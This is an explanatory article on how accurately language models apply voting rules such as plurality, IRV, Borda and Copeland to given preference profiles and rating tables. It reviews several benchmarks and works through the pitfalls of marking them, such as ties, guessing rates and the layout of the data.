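# Whether language models correctly apply voting rules to given preference profiles

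## Voting rules, preference profiles and what counts as a correct answer

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Its basic tool is the voting rule, a fixed procedure that takes everyone's ballots and returns a winner. Much of the subject goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, two eighteenth-century Frenchmen who disagreed about which procedure was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* still treats their dispute as open.

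A group that cannot agree on a restaurant or a budget can type everyone's ranking into a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ask which option won. Whether the group should trust the reply depends on three separate things: whether the model can apply a rule named in the prompt, which outcome it picks when the prompt names no rule, and whether its explanation matches what it did. The first can be checked against a correct answer. Once the prompt specifies the ballots and the rule (the instructed rule), the winner can be calculated, even if people disagree about whether the rule is a good one.

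In a separate line of research, language models cast votes rather than count them. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 vote on 24 city projects in Zurich and then counted the ballots themselves. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a benchmark in which a model may misreport its own ranking to get a better result. They report baselines from an exact solver (an "oracle") and from simple voting policies, but no scores for language models.

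### One profile, three winners

A preference profile lists every voter's ranking of the same options. Writers on voting usually group identical rankings to save space. *Selecting a voting method* (Saari, 2022) gives a small profile in which 15 people must agree on one drink: milk (A), beer (B) or wine (C).

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |

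Under **plurality**, the option with the most first-place votes wins. A has six, B five and C four, so A wins, even though nine of the 15 voters rank it last.

**Instant-runoff voting** (IRV), the single-winner form of ranked-choice voting, starts from the same count. If no option has a majority, it eliminates the option with the fewest first places and moves each of that option's ballots to the voter's next choice. Here a majority is eight, and no option has that many. C is eliminated with four first places, all four of its ballots move to B, and B beats A by 9 to 6.

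The **Borda count** uses each voter's whole ranking. With m options, a first place earns m−1 points, a second place m−2, and so on down to 0 for last place, so with three options the points are 2, 1 and 0. C gets 8 points from its four first places and 11 from its eleven second places, for a total of 19. B gets 14 and A gets 12, so C wins and the plurality order is reversed.

Condorcet's approach is to compare the options two at a time. An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority comparison is the **Condorcet winner**. In this profile the Condorcet winner is again C, which beats A by 9 to 6 and B by 10 to 5. **Copeland's method** gives each option one point per head-to-head win and half a point per tie, and elects the option with the highest score. C gets 2, B gets 1 (it beats A by 9 to 6) and A gets 0. Copeland's method always elects the Condorcet winner if there is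 one, because that option has won all of its comparisons and every other option has lost at least one.

An option's Borda score equals the total number of votes it receives across all its head-to-head comparisons. C's score, for example, is 9 + 10 = 19. Anyone checking a model's work can therefore use the head-to-head votes to verify the Borda totals. Copeland uses the same comparisons but counts only who wins each one.

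Saari concludes from the profile that a result may reflect the choice of method more than the wishes of the voters. A small change in scoring is enough to change the winner. If a first place is worth one point and a second place a fraction of a point, A wins only when that fraction is below 2/11. C wins with any larger fraction. B cannot win under this scoring and wins only when the votes are counted in rounds.

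### Separating Borda from Condorcet

A model that confused Borda with Copeland would still get the right answer on the drinks profile, because both rules elect C. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use a profile of five voters and three colours for which the two rules elect different winners.

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
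| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |

Red gets 3 Borda points from the first group and 4 from the second, for a total of 7. Blue gets 6 from the first group and none from the second, and green gets 2 in total, so red wins under Borda. But three of the five voters rank blue first, so blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner. Blue also wins under plurality, and under IRV at the first count.

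Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the Borda result as a defect because they think a majority's favourite ought to win. Saari would disagree, and his article defends the Borda count on the ground that the other rules discard information about voters' lower rankings. Foley and Maskin (2025), who argue in a primer for electing the Condorcet winner, grant that Borda takes some account of how strongly voters feel but object that it is open to strategic voting. This disagreement matters a good deal for marking, but only when a question names no rule, because red and blue then each have a respectable theory in their favour and there is no single correct answer to mark against.

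Some profiles have no Condorcet winner at all. The smallest standard example has three voters.

| Voter | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all give a three-way tie, because each option has one first place, 3 Borda points and a Copeland score of 1. The correct answer to a question about the Condorcet winner is that there is none, and the profile tests whether a model will say so. A plurality or Borda question about this profile tests only how the model handles a three-way tie.

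### Why a test needs profiles on which the rules disagree

If every rule elects the same option, a correct answer says nothing about which rule the model applied, or whether it applied one. Profiles like that are common. Foley and Maskin point out that an option with a majority of first places is at once the plurality winner, the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner, so such an election cannot tell those rules apart. (It may still single out Borda, as the blue and red profile does.)

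Even when profiles are drawn at random, different voting rules can often elect the same winner. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a probability of 0.824 that plurality and Borda agree when there are three options and very many voters, assuming that every way of dividing the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. A model told to use the Borda count that instead counted only first places would therefore name the right winner about 82 percent of the time on such profiles, and a reader who saw only the score might conclude that it could apply the Borda count fairly well.

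Real rankings have the same weakness on average, though sources differ widely. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats sports results, music charts and city rankings as elections. In 86 percent of them, one option beats every other by a strict majority, making it the Condorcet winner, and each of the rules compared, among them plurality, Borda and IRV, elects that option at least 88 percent of the time. The city rankings are the exception, since only 37 percent have a Condorcet winner, and plurality elects it in just 46 percent of those. They are therefore a better starting point for a tester who wants realistic ballots on which the rules choose different winners than, say, the boxing tables, where the rankings hardly differ from one another.

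The other way is to construct profiles with the desired disagreement, or to draw many and keep only those that have it. The resulting score no longer estimates how often a model would be right on ordinary ballots, but I think that tradeoff is worth making when the question is whether a model can execute a rule.

### Reading a wrong answer

When the rules disagree on a profile, wrong answers are also informative, because each can be compared with the winners under the other rules. In the example of the 15 drinkers, a model that answers C when told to use plurality has moved to the compromise option, meaning one that few voters rank last even if few rank it first (nobody ranks C last). A model that answers A when told to use IRV has stopped after the first count. A model that answers A when told to use Borda has apparently looked only at first places.

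When a model's answer matches the winner under another rule, the match is only a clue that the model applied that rule. In the profile above, A, B and C have 6, 5 and 4 first places. A model that misread two of A's ballots as ballots for C would count 4, 5 and 6 and announce C, even though it had tried to follow the prompt. This kind of error is less likely to explain a match in Saari's profile, where 100 voters rank five actors and all put Smith second. Smith wins under Borda and beats every rival head-to-head, but he has no first places. A small slip in counting first places could not make him the plurality winner, so a model that names him under plurality has probably done something other than miscount first places.

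*Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026), includes a profile that illustrates another pitfall, which arises with more options. The profile has 100 voters and five options, relabelled P to T here.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 33 | P, Q, R, S, T |
| 16 | Q, S, R, T, P |
| 3 | R, S, Q, P, T |
| 8 | R, T, Q, S, P |
| 18 | S, T, R, Q, P |
| 22 | T, R, Q, S, P |

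Plurality elects P with 33 first places. Borda elects Q, by 247 points to R's 244. R is the Condorcet winner, though it beats Q by only 51 to 49. IRV elects S. T wins if the two options with the most first places, P and T, go to a single runoff, which is how France elects its president. Every option wins under some well-known rule, so a model that answered at random would appear to be switching between these rules.

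A claim of bias needs a comparison with chance over many profiles. Suppose a model gets 40 three-option plurality questions wrong, and each question includes a compromise option that is not the right answer. If the errors fell at random on the two wrong options, about 20 would land on the compromise, so 20 would not be evidence of bias, but 35 would be very hard to attribute to luck. This baseline is rough, since miscounts will tend to favour the runner-up. The tester also has to shuffle the names and the order of the options. Yang and colleagues found that the order of the list influenced how their models voted. If the compromise option always came last, a habit of picking the last item would look like a bias towards compromise.

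### How marking can mislead

Ties are the most common source of trouble, because a rule's name often does not settle them. Procaccia and Singh give a profile with five voters and four options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | C, B, D, A |
| 1 | D, B, C, A |

Under IRV, A has two first places, and B, C and D tie for the fewest with one each. Procaccia and Singh break the tie alphabetically and remove B, after which C wins. Removing C or D first elects B. The version of the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy removes all the tied options at once, which leaves A as the winner. A, B and C are therefore all defensible answers for this profile. Adding "break ties alphabetically" to the prompt does not fully resolve the ambiguity. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also use a fixed order, but they remove the tied option ranked lowest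 in it. With an alphabetical order, they would remove D, and B would win.

Copeland's method has a similar ambiguity in how it treats ties. Usually, each option in a tied comparison gets half a point. Procaccia and Singh describe an older relative, Llull's rule, that gives both options a full point, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) defines Copeland so that a fixed order decides each tied pair. The choice can change the winner. If a tie is worth half a point, an option with two wins and a loss scores the same as one with a win and two ties, at 2 points each. If a tie is worth a full point, the second option leads 3 to 2. An odd number of voters with complete rankings prevents tied pairs, but first-place counts and Borda totals can still tie.

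How much an unstated tie-break matters depends on the size of the profile. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, found ties in 1.6 percent of a collection of real ranking data under Borda and 2.6 percent under Copeland. Under veto, where the option with the fewest last places wins, 31.3 percent were tied, because many of those profiles had more options than voters. Test questions tend to use small profiles. If five voters choose their favourites among three options at random, two options tie for the plurality lead in 90 of the 243 possible cases, or 37 percent. A tester who draws such profiles without stating a tie-break will mark some valid answers wrong.

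One remedy is to give credit for naming any of the tied winners, which is fair to the model but makes a correct guess more likely. With three options and two of them tied, a random guess is right two times in three, and on the three-voter cycle every guess is right. A score that combines questions with and without ties is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports a separate score for each kind.

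A model can miscount and still name the right winner. For example, a model might apply Borda to the 15 drinkers but overlook the five voters who put B first. Its totals would be 14 for C, 12 for A and 4 for B, so it would correctly name C despite ignoring a third of the electorate. Checking the totals as well as the winner would catch this, provided the checker accepts equivalent versions of Borda. Foley and Maskin award 3, 2 and 1 points where others award 2, 1 and 0. On complete rankings, their version adds the same amount to every option's total, so a model that reports 34 points for C instead of 19 may have made no mistake. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues scored outcomes and ignored explanations to avoid rewarding fluent but incorrect reasoning, and they acknowledge that outcomes alone do not fully show why a model failed.

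Finally, the chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of options. A blind guess is right one time in three with three options and one time in five with five. If p is the share of correct answers and k the number of options, the usual correction is (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. A model that gets half its answers right scores 0.25 on three-option questions and 0.375 on five-option questions, so the same raw score reflects better performance when there are more options. In tasks with more complicated answers, the chance of guessing correctly can also depend on the voting rule. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues calculated that, with the same numbers of voters and options, a randomly chosen ballot would succeed as a strategic vote 12.8 percent of the time under Borda and 29.9 percent under IRV when success was possible.

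## Test questions on named voting rules: STEER and the Social Choice Quiz

*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test language models on voting rules, as part of a broader test of whether they make decisions the way economic theory recommends. It lists 64 "elements of rationality", abilities for which a right answer is well defined, and provides questions for 49 of them. The elements range from arithmetic to making decisions on behalf of other people, which includes voting.

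STEER's social choice module has one element each for plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's method. In each, the model has to find the winner under the rule's standard definition, which for Copeland gives half a point for a tied comparison. A neighbouring module separately tests whether the model knows what a rule guarantees. It covers axioms such as the requirement that if everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking must put A above B.

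### How STEER's questions came about

Raman and colleagues needed far more questions than they could write by hand. For each element, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a good example and instructions on what makes a good question, and told it to write variations on the story with named placeholders for the numbers. *2024 AAAI Rationality Report Cards* (2024), a set of slides on the project, shows a template of this kind about two card games, with placeholders for the entry fee, the prize and the odds. A program can then fill in the numbers and calculate the answer, so the answer doesn't depend on GPT-4 Turbo's arithmetic.

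The process yielded 24,500 multiple-choice questions, an average of 500 per element. They vary in subject, such as finance or medicine, and in difficulty, which the team graded on a scale it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Two people checked a sample of 2,450 questions and judged 98.54 percent of them valid.

The paper's description of its method omits the number of voters and options in the voting questions. It also doesn't mention filtering out profiles on which the rules agree, so a model could have earned credit on Borda questions by counting first places. Every question has exactly one correct choice, so the team must have either avoided tied profiles or fixed a tie-breaking rule, but the description doesn't specify which.

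### What the 2024 models scored

The team tested 14 models, from the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama up to GPT-4 Turbo, in a version that OpenAI released in November 2023. All of them are long superseded, and their scores are of historical interest only. These are some of the averages over the whole benchmark:

| Model | Correct answers | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.61% | 0.3302 |
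| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.69% | 0.3071 |
| Llama-2 70b | 41.73% | 0.2897 |
| Falcon 40b | 34.55% | 0.0765 |
| Llama-2 7b | 9.06% | −0.4344 |

Normalized accuracy is meant to correct for guessing. Raman and colleagues describe it as the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the accuracy of random guessing. This can't be quite right, because a perfect model would score (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3 on a four-choice question, yet they put the maximum at 1. They interpret GPT-4 Turbo's 0.33 as closing a third of the gap between guessing and perfect answers, which corresponds to dividing by one minus the accuracy of random guessing. The two formulas agree only when there are two choices.

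Another oddity in the table is that GPT-4 Turbo leads Llama-2 70b by 22 percentage points in correct answers but by only 0.04 in normalized accuracy. No single guessing rate could produce both gaps under either formula, so relying on small differences in the normalized column would be unwise.

The bottom row, where Llama-2 7b scores 9 percent, is also strange, because random guessing among ten or fewer choices should get at least 10 percent right on average. The low score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, in which case the score partly measures whether it could follow the format.

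Raman and colleagues draw no conclusion about which of the three voting rules (plurality, Borda and Copeland) was hardest for models. Their tables average over the whole benchmark, and although they chart the social choice module's scores separately, their discussion of the results doesn't cover the voting rules. One would expect Borda to be harder than plurality because it takes more work. With five voters and four options, a plurality count needs five first places, while a Borda count needs the position of every option on every ballot, or 20 entries. Copeland's method needs six head-to-head comparisons across five ballots, or 30 checks. This expectation also fits the paper's finding that models almost always did worse on advanced elements than on the simpler ones they build on.

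The averages in the table also come from models that answered without any special prompting. When Raman and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning, every model's overall performance improved. Worked examples in the prompt also helped, up to about three. A rule like Copeland's method is much harder to apply without writing anything down, since it involves 30 checks. A low score in 2024 could therefore mean that a model had not learned the rule, or that it had learned the rule but couldn't apply it without writing out the steps.

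A follow-up benchmark, *STEER-ME*, tested 27 models on microeconomic reasoning with both free-text and multiple-choice questions. It found systematic failures to generalize across question formats and changes in wording. This is a reason for caution about multiple-choice scores on voting too, because a group that types in its rankings doesn't supply a list of answers with exactly one correct option.

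### The Social Choice Quiz

In February 2026, Dominik Peters, a researcher in computational social choice, gave 25 multiple-choice questions to ten much more recent models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral (*Social Choice Quiz Results*, 2026). The questions would suit an exam for a graduate course in the subject. Most allow several correct options, and a model earns the point only if it selects exactly the right set.

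Ten of the questions are about electing committees, dividing goods fairly, and allotting seats to parties. The other 15 are about rankings and single-winner rules, and the last column below is a recount of Peters's published answers for those 15.

| Model | All 25 questions | The 15 on single-winner voting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, second attempt | 17 | 12 |
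| Gemini 3 Flash, first attempt | 16 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12 | 9 |
| Grok | 8 | 7 |
| o3 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 3 |

Most models score higher on the single-winner voting questions than on the quiz as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches the first Gemini 3 Flash run on those questions, though it scores four points lower on the full quiz.

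The 25 questions are about which properties a rule has or what is true of elections in general. None gives a preference profile and asks who won. The closest to a computation is a question about how many queries an IRV count could need with n voters and m options. Each query asks one voter for a favourite among some set of options, and there is no other way to learn the voters' preferences.

The correct answer is on the order of n log m, for n voters and m options. After asking everyone in the first round, the counter only has to go back to the voters whose favourite has just dropped out. The option that drops out has the fewest first places, so when k options remain it holds at most n/k of the ballots. The total is therefore at most n + n/m + n/(m−1) + … + n/2, which grows like n log m. Only the first run of Gemini 3 Flash got this right. The other ten runs, including that model's second,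 chose an answer on the order of n times m, which would be the total if the counter asked everyone again in every round.

Another question asks for the smallest number of voters that can leave four options without a Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner must beat every rival, two voters with different favourites are enough, because those favourites tie. If tying a rival also counts, either voter's favourite qualifies, and it takes a cycle among three voters to leave no winner. Eight runs chose the same option, which Peters marked wrong. This may be a shared mistake or a disagreement about the definition.

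### Knowing about Borda and computing a Borda winner

Several of the questions are about the Borda count. One, a good example of what this kind of test measures, asks whether Borda satisfies the majority criterion, which requires that an option ranked first by more than half the voters win. The choices are yes, no, yes for two candidates only, and yes for two or three candidates only.

In the worst case for a majority favourite, a share x of the voters rank it first and everyone else ranks it last, while a single rival comes second on the first group's ballots and first on the rest. With m options, the favourite averages (m−1)x points per voter, and the rival averages (m−2)x + (m−1)(1−x) = (m−1) − x. The favourite therefore loses whenever x is below (m−1)/m.

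With two options that threshold is one half, so a majority favourite can't lose. It rises to two thirds with three options and three quarters with four, so the correct choice is "yes for two candidates only". In the profile of five voters and three colours from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, blue has three fifths of the first places, which is less than two thirds, and red wins by 7 points to 6.

Nine of the 11 runs answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered "no", the usual textbook answer. In a separate question on Borda's properties, no run listed the majority criterion. So every model in the quiz had apparently learned the basic fact that Borda can reject a majority favourite.

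Knowing that Borda can reject a majority favourite is not enough to find the winner of a particular election. Suppose one of the two voters who rank blue last switches to the order blue, red, green. Blue now has four first places and 8 Borda points, red has 6 and green has 1, so blue wins. Blue is a majority favourite in both profiles but wins only the second, and the only way to tell them apart is to add up the points. A model could answer every question about the majority criterion correctly and still get the second election wrong, for example by applying that fact to both profiles and naming red each time.

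Conversely, a few lines of ordinary code can compute Borda winners without containing anything about the majority criterion. A group needs the calculation to count its ballots, but the theory is more useful while it is still deciding which rule to adopt, and Peters's quiz is the more relevant test for that purpose.

Neither test shows whether models that do well on the theory also count well. The quiz has no counting questions, and although STEER has questions of both kinds, Raman and colleagues don't report a comparison between them.

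### How much the quiz scores can bear

Peters put all 25 questions in a single prompt, and notes that the quiz therefore also tests stamina and the ability to keep the questions apart. The answers to two widely separated questions are some evidence that the models did keep them apart. Both questions test whether Borda can elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every head-to-head comparison. It can't, because such an option gets less than half the votes in each comparison, so its Borda total, the sum of those votes, must be below average. Nine of the eleven runs got both questions right, and the other two, o3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, got both wrong. Those repeated errors look more like a settled misconception than confusion from a long prompt, though a single pair of questions can't rule out confusion elsewhere.

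An answer gets credit only if it selects all the correct options and no others. One question asks which of six rules satisfy participation, meaning that a voter never gets a worse result by voting. The correct options are plurality and Borda. OpenAI's o3 selected plurality but missed Borda, while Mistral selected every rule except plurality, and both got zero. Random ticking on a six-option question would be right one time in 64. Peters's scores therefore can't be compared with STEER's, and GPT-5.2's 48 percent doesn't mean that it knows less than GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 64 percent.

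At least two questions seem to be flawed. One includes the statement that, under Borda, an option that wins outright in one profile and is among the winners in another must win the second profile outright. That is the wording on the results page, and it is false because the second profile may be a tie. Peters counts the statement as correct and presumably meant the profile that combines both groups of voters, for which it is true. Six runs lost the point only because they left the statement out. If the models saw the same wording, those six runs had the better answer. Marking them right, and the runs that included the statement wrong, would cut Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's lead over the better Flash run from three points to one.

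The other problem is a question on allotting seats. In the published totals, no run seems to have received a point for it, not even the five that match the printed key. That key omits the Balinski–Young quota method, which has the property in question, so the other six runs may deserve the point instead. Either way, some totals are probably one point too low.

A bigger limitation is that nearly every model took the quiz only once. Only Gemini 3 Flash took it twice, and it changed its answers to three of the 25 questions, though its total changed by only one point. Scores would also vary with the choice of questions. For a model that gets about half of such questions right, the standard deviation from one set of 25 to another would be about 2.5 points. The gap between 20 and 5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the order in the middle of the table is weak evidence of which models are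 better.

The models also differed in web access. Peters turned it off where he could, but Grok ran many searches. Grok still scored only 8, though one run is not enough to tell how it would have scored without searching.

### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues covers plurality, Borda, approval voting, IRV and Copeland. Models respond with a ballot instead of naming the winner, but to choose a good ballot, a model has to work out who would win if it voted honestly and who would win under each alternative ballot. There are 23 alternatives if it must rank four options. The planned study would present 600 elections to four model configurations under four different prompts, for 9,600 responses in total.

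That makes the task much harder than a single count, and a failure would be difficult to interpret. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose to record "near misses", in which a model departs from its honest ballot and gains nothing even though a better ballot existed. Some near misses would come from miscounting, but a model that counted perfectly could also miss the better ballot if it tried only two or three. The part of their program that determines the winner could provide the answer key for a simpler test, in which the model is given the ballots and names the winner.

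A brief literature search found no controlled test from 2025 or 2026 that measures how accurately language models identify plurality, Borda, Copeland and Condorcet winners from given preference profiles and reports a separate score for each.

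## Small models applying four rules to tables of up to 400 ratings

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) ran a controlled test of whether language models correctly apply rules to ratings. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, they gave language models tables in which every member of a group had scored every option, told the models which rule to apply, and compared the answers with the output of ordinary code. The researchers work on group recommender systems, which suggest a restaurant, a playlist or a trip to several people at once. Many of these systems use rules inspired by social choice theory to combine each person's numerical ratings into one suggestion.

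### Four rules for ratings

Unlike rankings, ratings show how far apart a person places the options as well as their order. The experiment used four rules for combining ratings.

**Additive Utilitarian** (ADD) picks the option with the largest sum of ratings, which is also the one with the highest average if everyone has rated everything. **Least Misery** (LMS) picks the option whose lowest rating is highest, so one very low rating can keep an option from winning even if everyone else rates it highly. **Most Pleasure** (MPL) picks the option with the highest single rating, regardless of its other ratings. **Approval Voting on ratings** (APP) picks the option with the most ratings above a fixed threshold.

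Waterschoot and colleagues print an example with two users and five items. The last four rows below follow from the two users' ratings.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Second user | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Sum (ADD) | 14 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Lowest rating (LMS) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Highest rating (MPL) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
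| Ratings above 6 (APP) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Item 5 wins under ADD with 16 points and under LMS with a lowest rating of 7. Items 1 and 4 tie under MPL because each received a 10 from one user, even though the other user rated it only 4.

The APP result depends on the threshold. Item 5 wins alone if the threshold is 4, 5 or 6, but items 1, 4 and 5 tie if it is 7. The article doesn't state the experiment's threshold. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025), a related study with human participants, set it at 3 on a five-point scale. That is 60 percent of the maximum, which would be 6 here.

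A recommender might benefit from switching between these rules. In *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 288 people to judge suggestions made to groups with different patterns of agreement. MPL did worst in groups where one member disagreed with all the others, but was among the best rules for groups with similar tastes. ADD got the best results in groups whose members all disagreed. A language model would be convenient in such a system if it could reliably apply whichever rule the prompt described.

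### The experiment

Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,000 fictitious groups of 2, 4 or 8 members, each with 5, 10, 25 or 50 items to choose from, so the tables had from 10 to 400 ratings. According to the description of the method, the ratings were random numbers between 0 and 10, but the caption of the two-user example gives a scale of 1 to 10. Users had random ID numbers and items had names like "Item_1", so the models could use only the ratings.

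For each group, the team picked one of the four rules at random and described its procedure in the prompt. They also told the model to list all winners if there was a tie. The model had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, with one field for the rule and another for the recommendation.

The four models were Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Phi4 (14 billion). All were compressed to between 4 and 9 gigabytes, small enough to run on a local machine. A recommender can therefore use them without sending the group's ratings elsewhere, which is part of their appeal. They were small models even in 2025, so their scores are little guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do.

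### Accuracy falls as the tables grow

Phi4 had an accuracy of 0.83 over the 1,000 groups, Mistral 0.73, and Llama and Gemma 0.56 each. These averages depend heavily on the mix of table sizes. Phi4 was almost perfect on tables of up to 80 ratings, and all four models got worse from 100 ratings upward. Mistral was the most accurate at 100 and 200 ratings, and Phi4 at 400.

Waterschoot and colleagues describe the decline in terms of the total number of ratings, which they call group complexity. But the number of items may matter more around the point where Phi4 starts to fail. Every table with 80 ratings has 8 members and 10 items. Tables with 2 members and 50 items have just 20 more ratings, yet Phi4's accuracy on them was only 0.74. The model had five times as many items to compare, which seems a more likely cause than the 20 extra ratings.

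With the number of items held at 50, Phi4's accuracy also fell as the group grew, from 0.74 for 2 members to 0.53 for 4 and 0.40 for 8.

Applying ADD to 8 members and 50 items takes seven additions per item, or 350 in all, and then a comparison of 50 totals. The reply format had no field for the totals, so a model that followed it had to name the winner without writing any of them down. The decline at 100 ratings may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of answering without written working, and a model that listed the totals first might have handled larger tables.

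Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, found that three newer models applied ADD and LMS without error, but tested them only on tables with two users and five options. These tables have 10 ratings each, the smallest size in the 2025 experiment, and Phi4 was also nearly perfect at that size. Du's result therefore doesn't show how well the newer models would handle 400 ratings.

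### How ties raise the scores

Waterschoot and colleagues marked an answer correct if it shared at least one item with the list of tied winners, reasoning that a recommender ends up suggesting one item and any of the winners will do. This is sensible for a working recommender, but some rules produce very long lists of winners on large tables.

Take a table with 8 members and 50 items, and suppose that every whole number from 0 to 10 is equally likely as a rating. Among 400 ratings there will almost certainly be a 10 somewhere, so every item with at least one 10 wins under MPL. The chance that a given member does not give a particular item a 10 is 10/11, and the chance that none of the eight does is (10/11)⁸, or about 0.467. Each item therefore has a 53.3 percent chance of being among the winners, and about 27 of the 50 items will tie. A model that names one item at random will be right about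 53 percent of the time. (If the scale starts at 1, the figure is 57 percent.)

The same assumptions give much smaller numbers for the other rules. The table compares these numbers with the four models' average accuracy over all table sizes, using an APP threshold of 6.

| Rule | Average accuracy of the models | Expected winners with 8 members and 50 items | Chance that a random item is right |
|---|---|---|---|
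| MPL | 0.82 | 27 | 53% |
| APP | 0.69 | 2.3 | 5% |
| ADD | 0.62 | 1.2 | 2% |
| LMS | 0.58 | 1.8 | 4% |

The models did best on the two rules with the most ties. MPL has a further advantage, since a model can get full credit on a large table by finding a single 10, without any arithmetic. About one rating in 11 is a 10, so the model wouldn't have to read many ratings to find one.

Luck explains only part of MPL's lead. Averaged over the 12 combinations of group size and item count, a randomly chosen item is correct about 36 percent of the time under MPL and 10 percent under ADD. The usual correction for guessing lowers MPL's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.72 and ADD's from 0.62 to 0.58, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 14.

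The low accuracy on LMS is harder to explain. LMS produces slightly more ties than ADD, so luck should have helped a little, yet its accuracy was the lowest of the four rules. People seem to find LMS comparatively easy. In the human study by Waterschoot and colleagues, 271 participants answered questions about recommendations for groups of five choosing among ten restaurants, and those given LMS did significantly better than those given APP. The models did better with APP than with LMS. The two results aren't directly comparable, because some of the questions for people were about spotting errors or changing the outcome, and the researchers had removed ties from the position in the ranking that mattered. Still, the human results make it less likely that LMS is simply a difficult idea. Models may make more errors with LMS because they have to find the lowest rating for each item and then the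 highest of those ratings.

A model can also score higher by naming more items. The rules produced an average of 2.87 winners per table. Mistral named an average of 3.80 items, Phi4 2.36, Gemma 2.02 and Llama 1.56. On a table with 8 members and 50 items, four items picked at random would include an MPL winner about 95 percent of the time. Waterschoot and colleagues acknowledge that long lists may partly explain Mistral's strong results on large tables.

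Another of their tests supports that suspicion. They asked Mistral and Phi4 to rank the top ten items in the 50-item tables and scored the lists with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for putting the right items near the top. For the first five places, Mistral scored 0.65 and Phi4 0.93 at 100 ratings. At 200 ratings, they scored 0.54 and 0.76. Phi4 therefore ordered the items better at both sizes, even though Mistral named winners more accurately there.

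Phi4's ranking score (NDCG) of 0.93 at 100 ratings is also well above its accuracy of 0.74 on 50-item tables of that size. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because NDCG gives partial credit, but when a model that produces a good top five misses the winner, it probably often does so by a narrow margin.

Phi4 didn't give overlong lists, so its accuracy is more trustworthy than Mistral's. But ties still inflate its accuracy of 0.40 on the largest tables. If a quarter of those tables used MPL, and Phi4 did at least as well on them as a random guess, then it was right only 20 to 36 percent of the time on the other three rules. It would be 20 percent if Phi4 got every MPL question right.

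A stricter test could mark only the first item in each answer, or require the complete list of winners. Waterschoot and colleagues say that requiring the complete list would lower accuracy considerably. Another remedy is a finer rating scale. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), a later study in which the prompt named no rule, used ratings from 0 to 100 to reduce ties. On that scale, a table with 8 members and 50 items would have about 4 tied winners under MPL instead of 27.

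### The same ratings in a different layout

The main experiment listed the ratings item by item, so the two-user example would give 4 and 10 for item 1, then 2 and 7 for item 2, and so on. Waterschoot and colleagues tried two other layouts with Phi4 on the 50-item tables. One was a JSON object that grouped the ratings by user, and the other was a plain table with a row for each user and a column for each item.

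| Ratings | Grouped by item | Grouped by user | Plain table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

At 200 ratings, grouping by user instead of by item cut accuracy by more than half, although the ratings and the rule were the same. At 400 ratings grouped by user, Phi4's accuracy was 0.16. That is no better than guessing, since the chances of guessing correctly in the earlier table (53, 5, 2 and 4 percent) also average 16 percent.

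The likely reason is that each of the four rules needs an item's ratings together, and grouping by item puts them side by side. If the prompt instead lists one user's 50 ratings, then the next user's 50, the model has to collect the four ratings for item 30 from widely separated places, which is harder than adding them, and repeat this for every other item.

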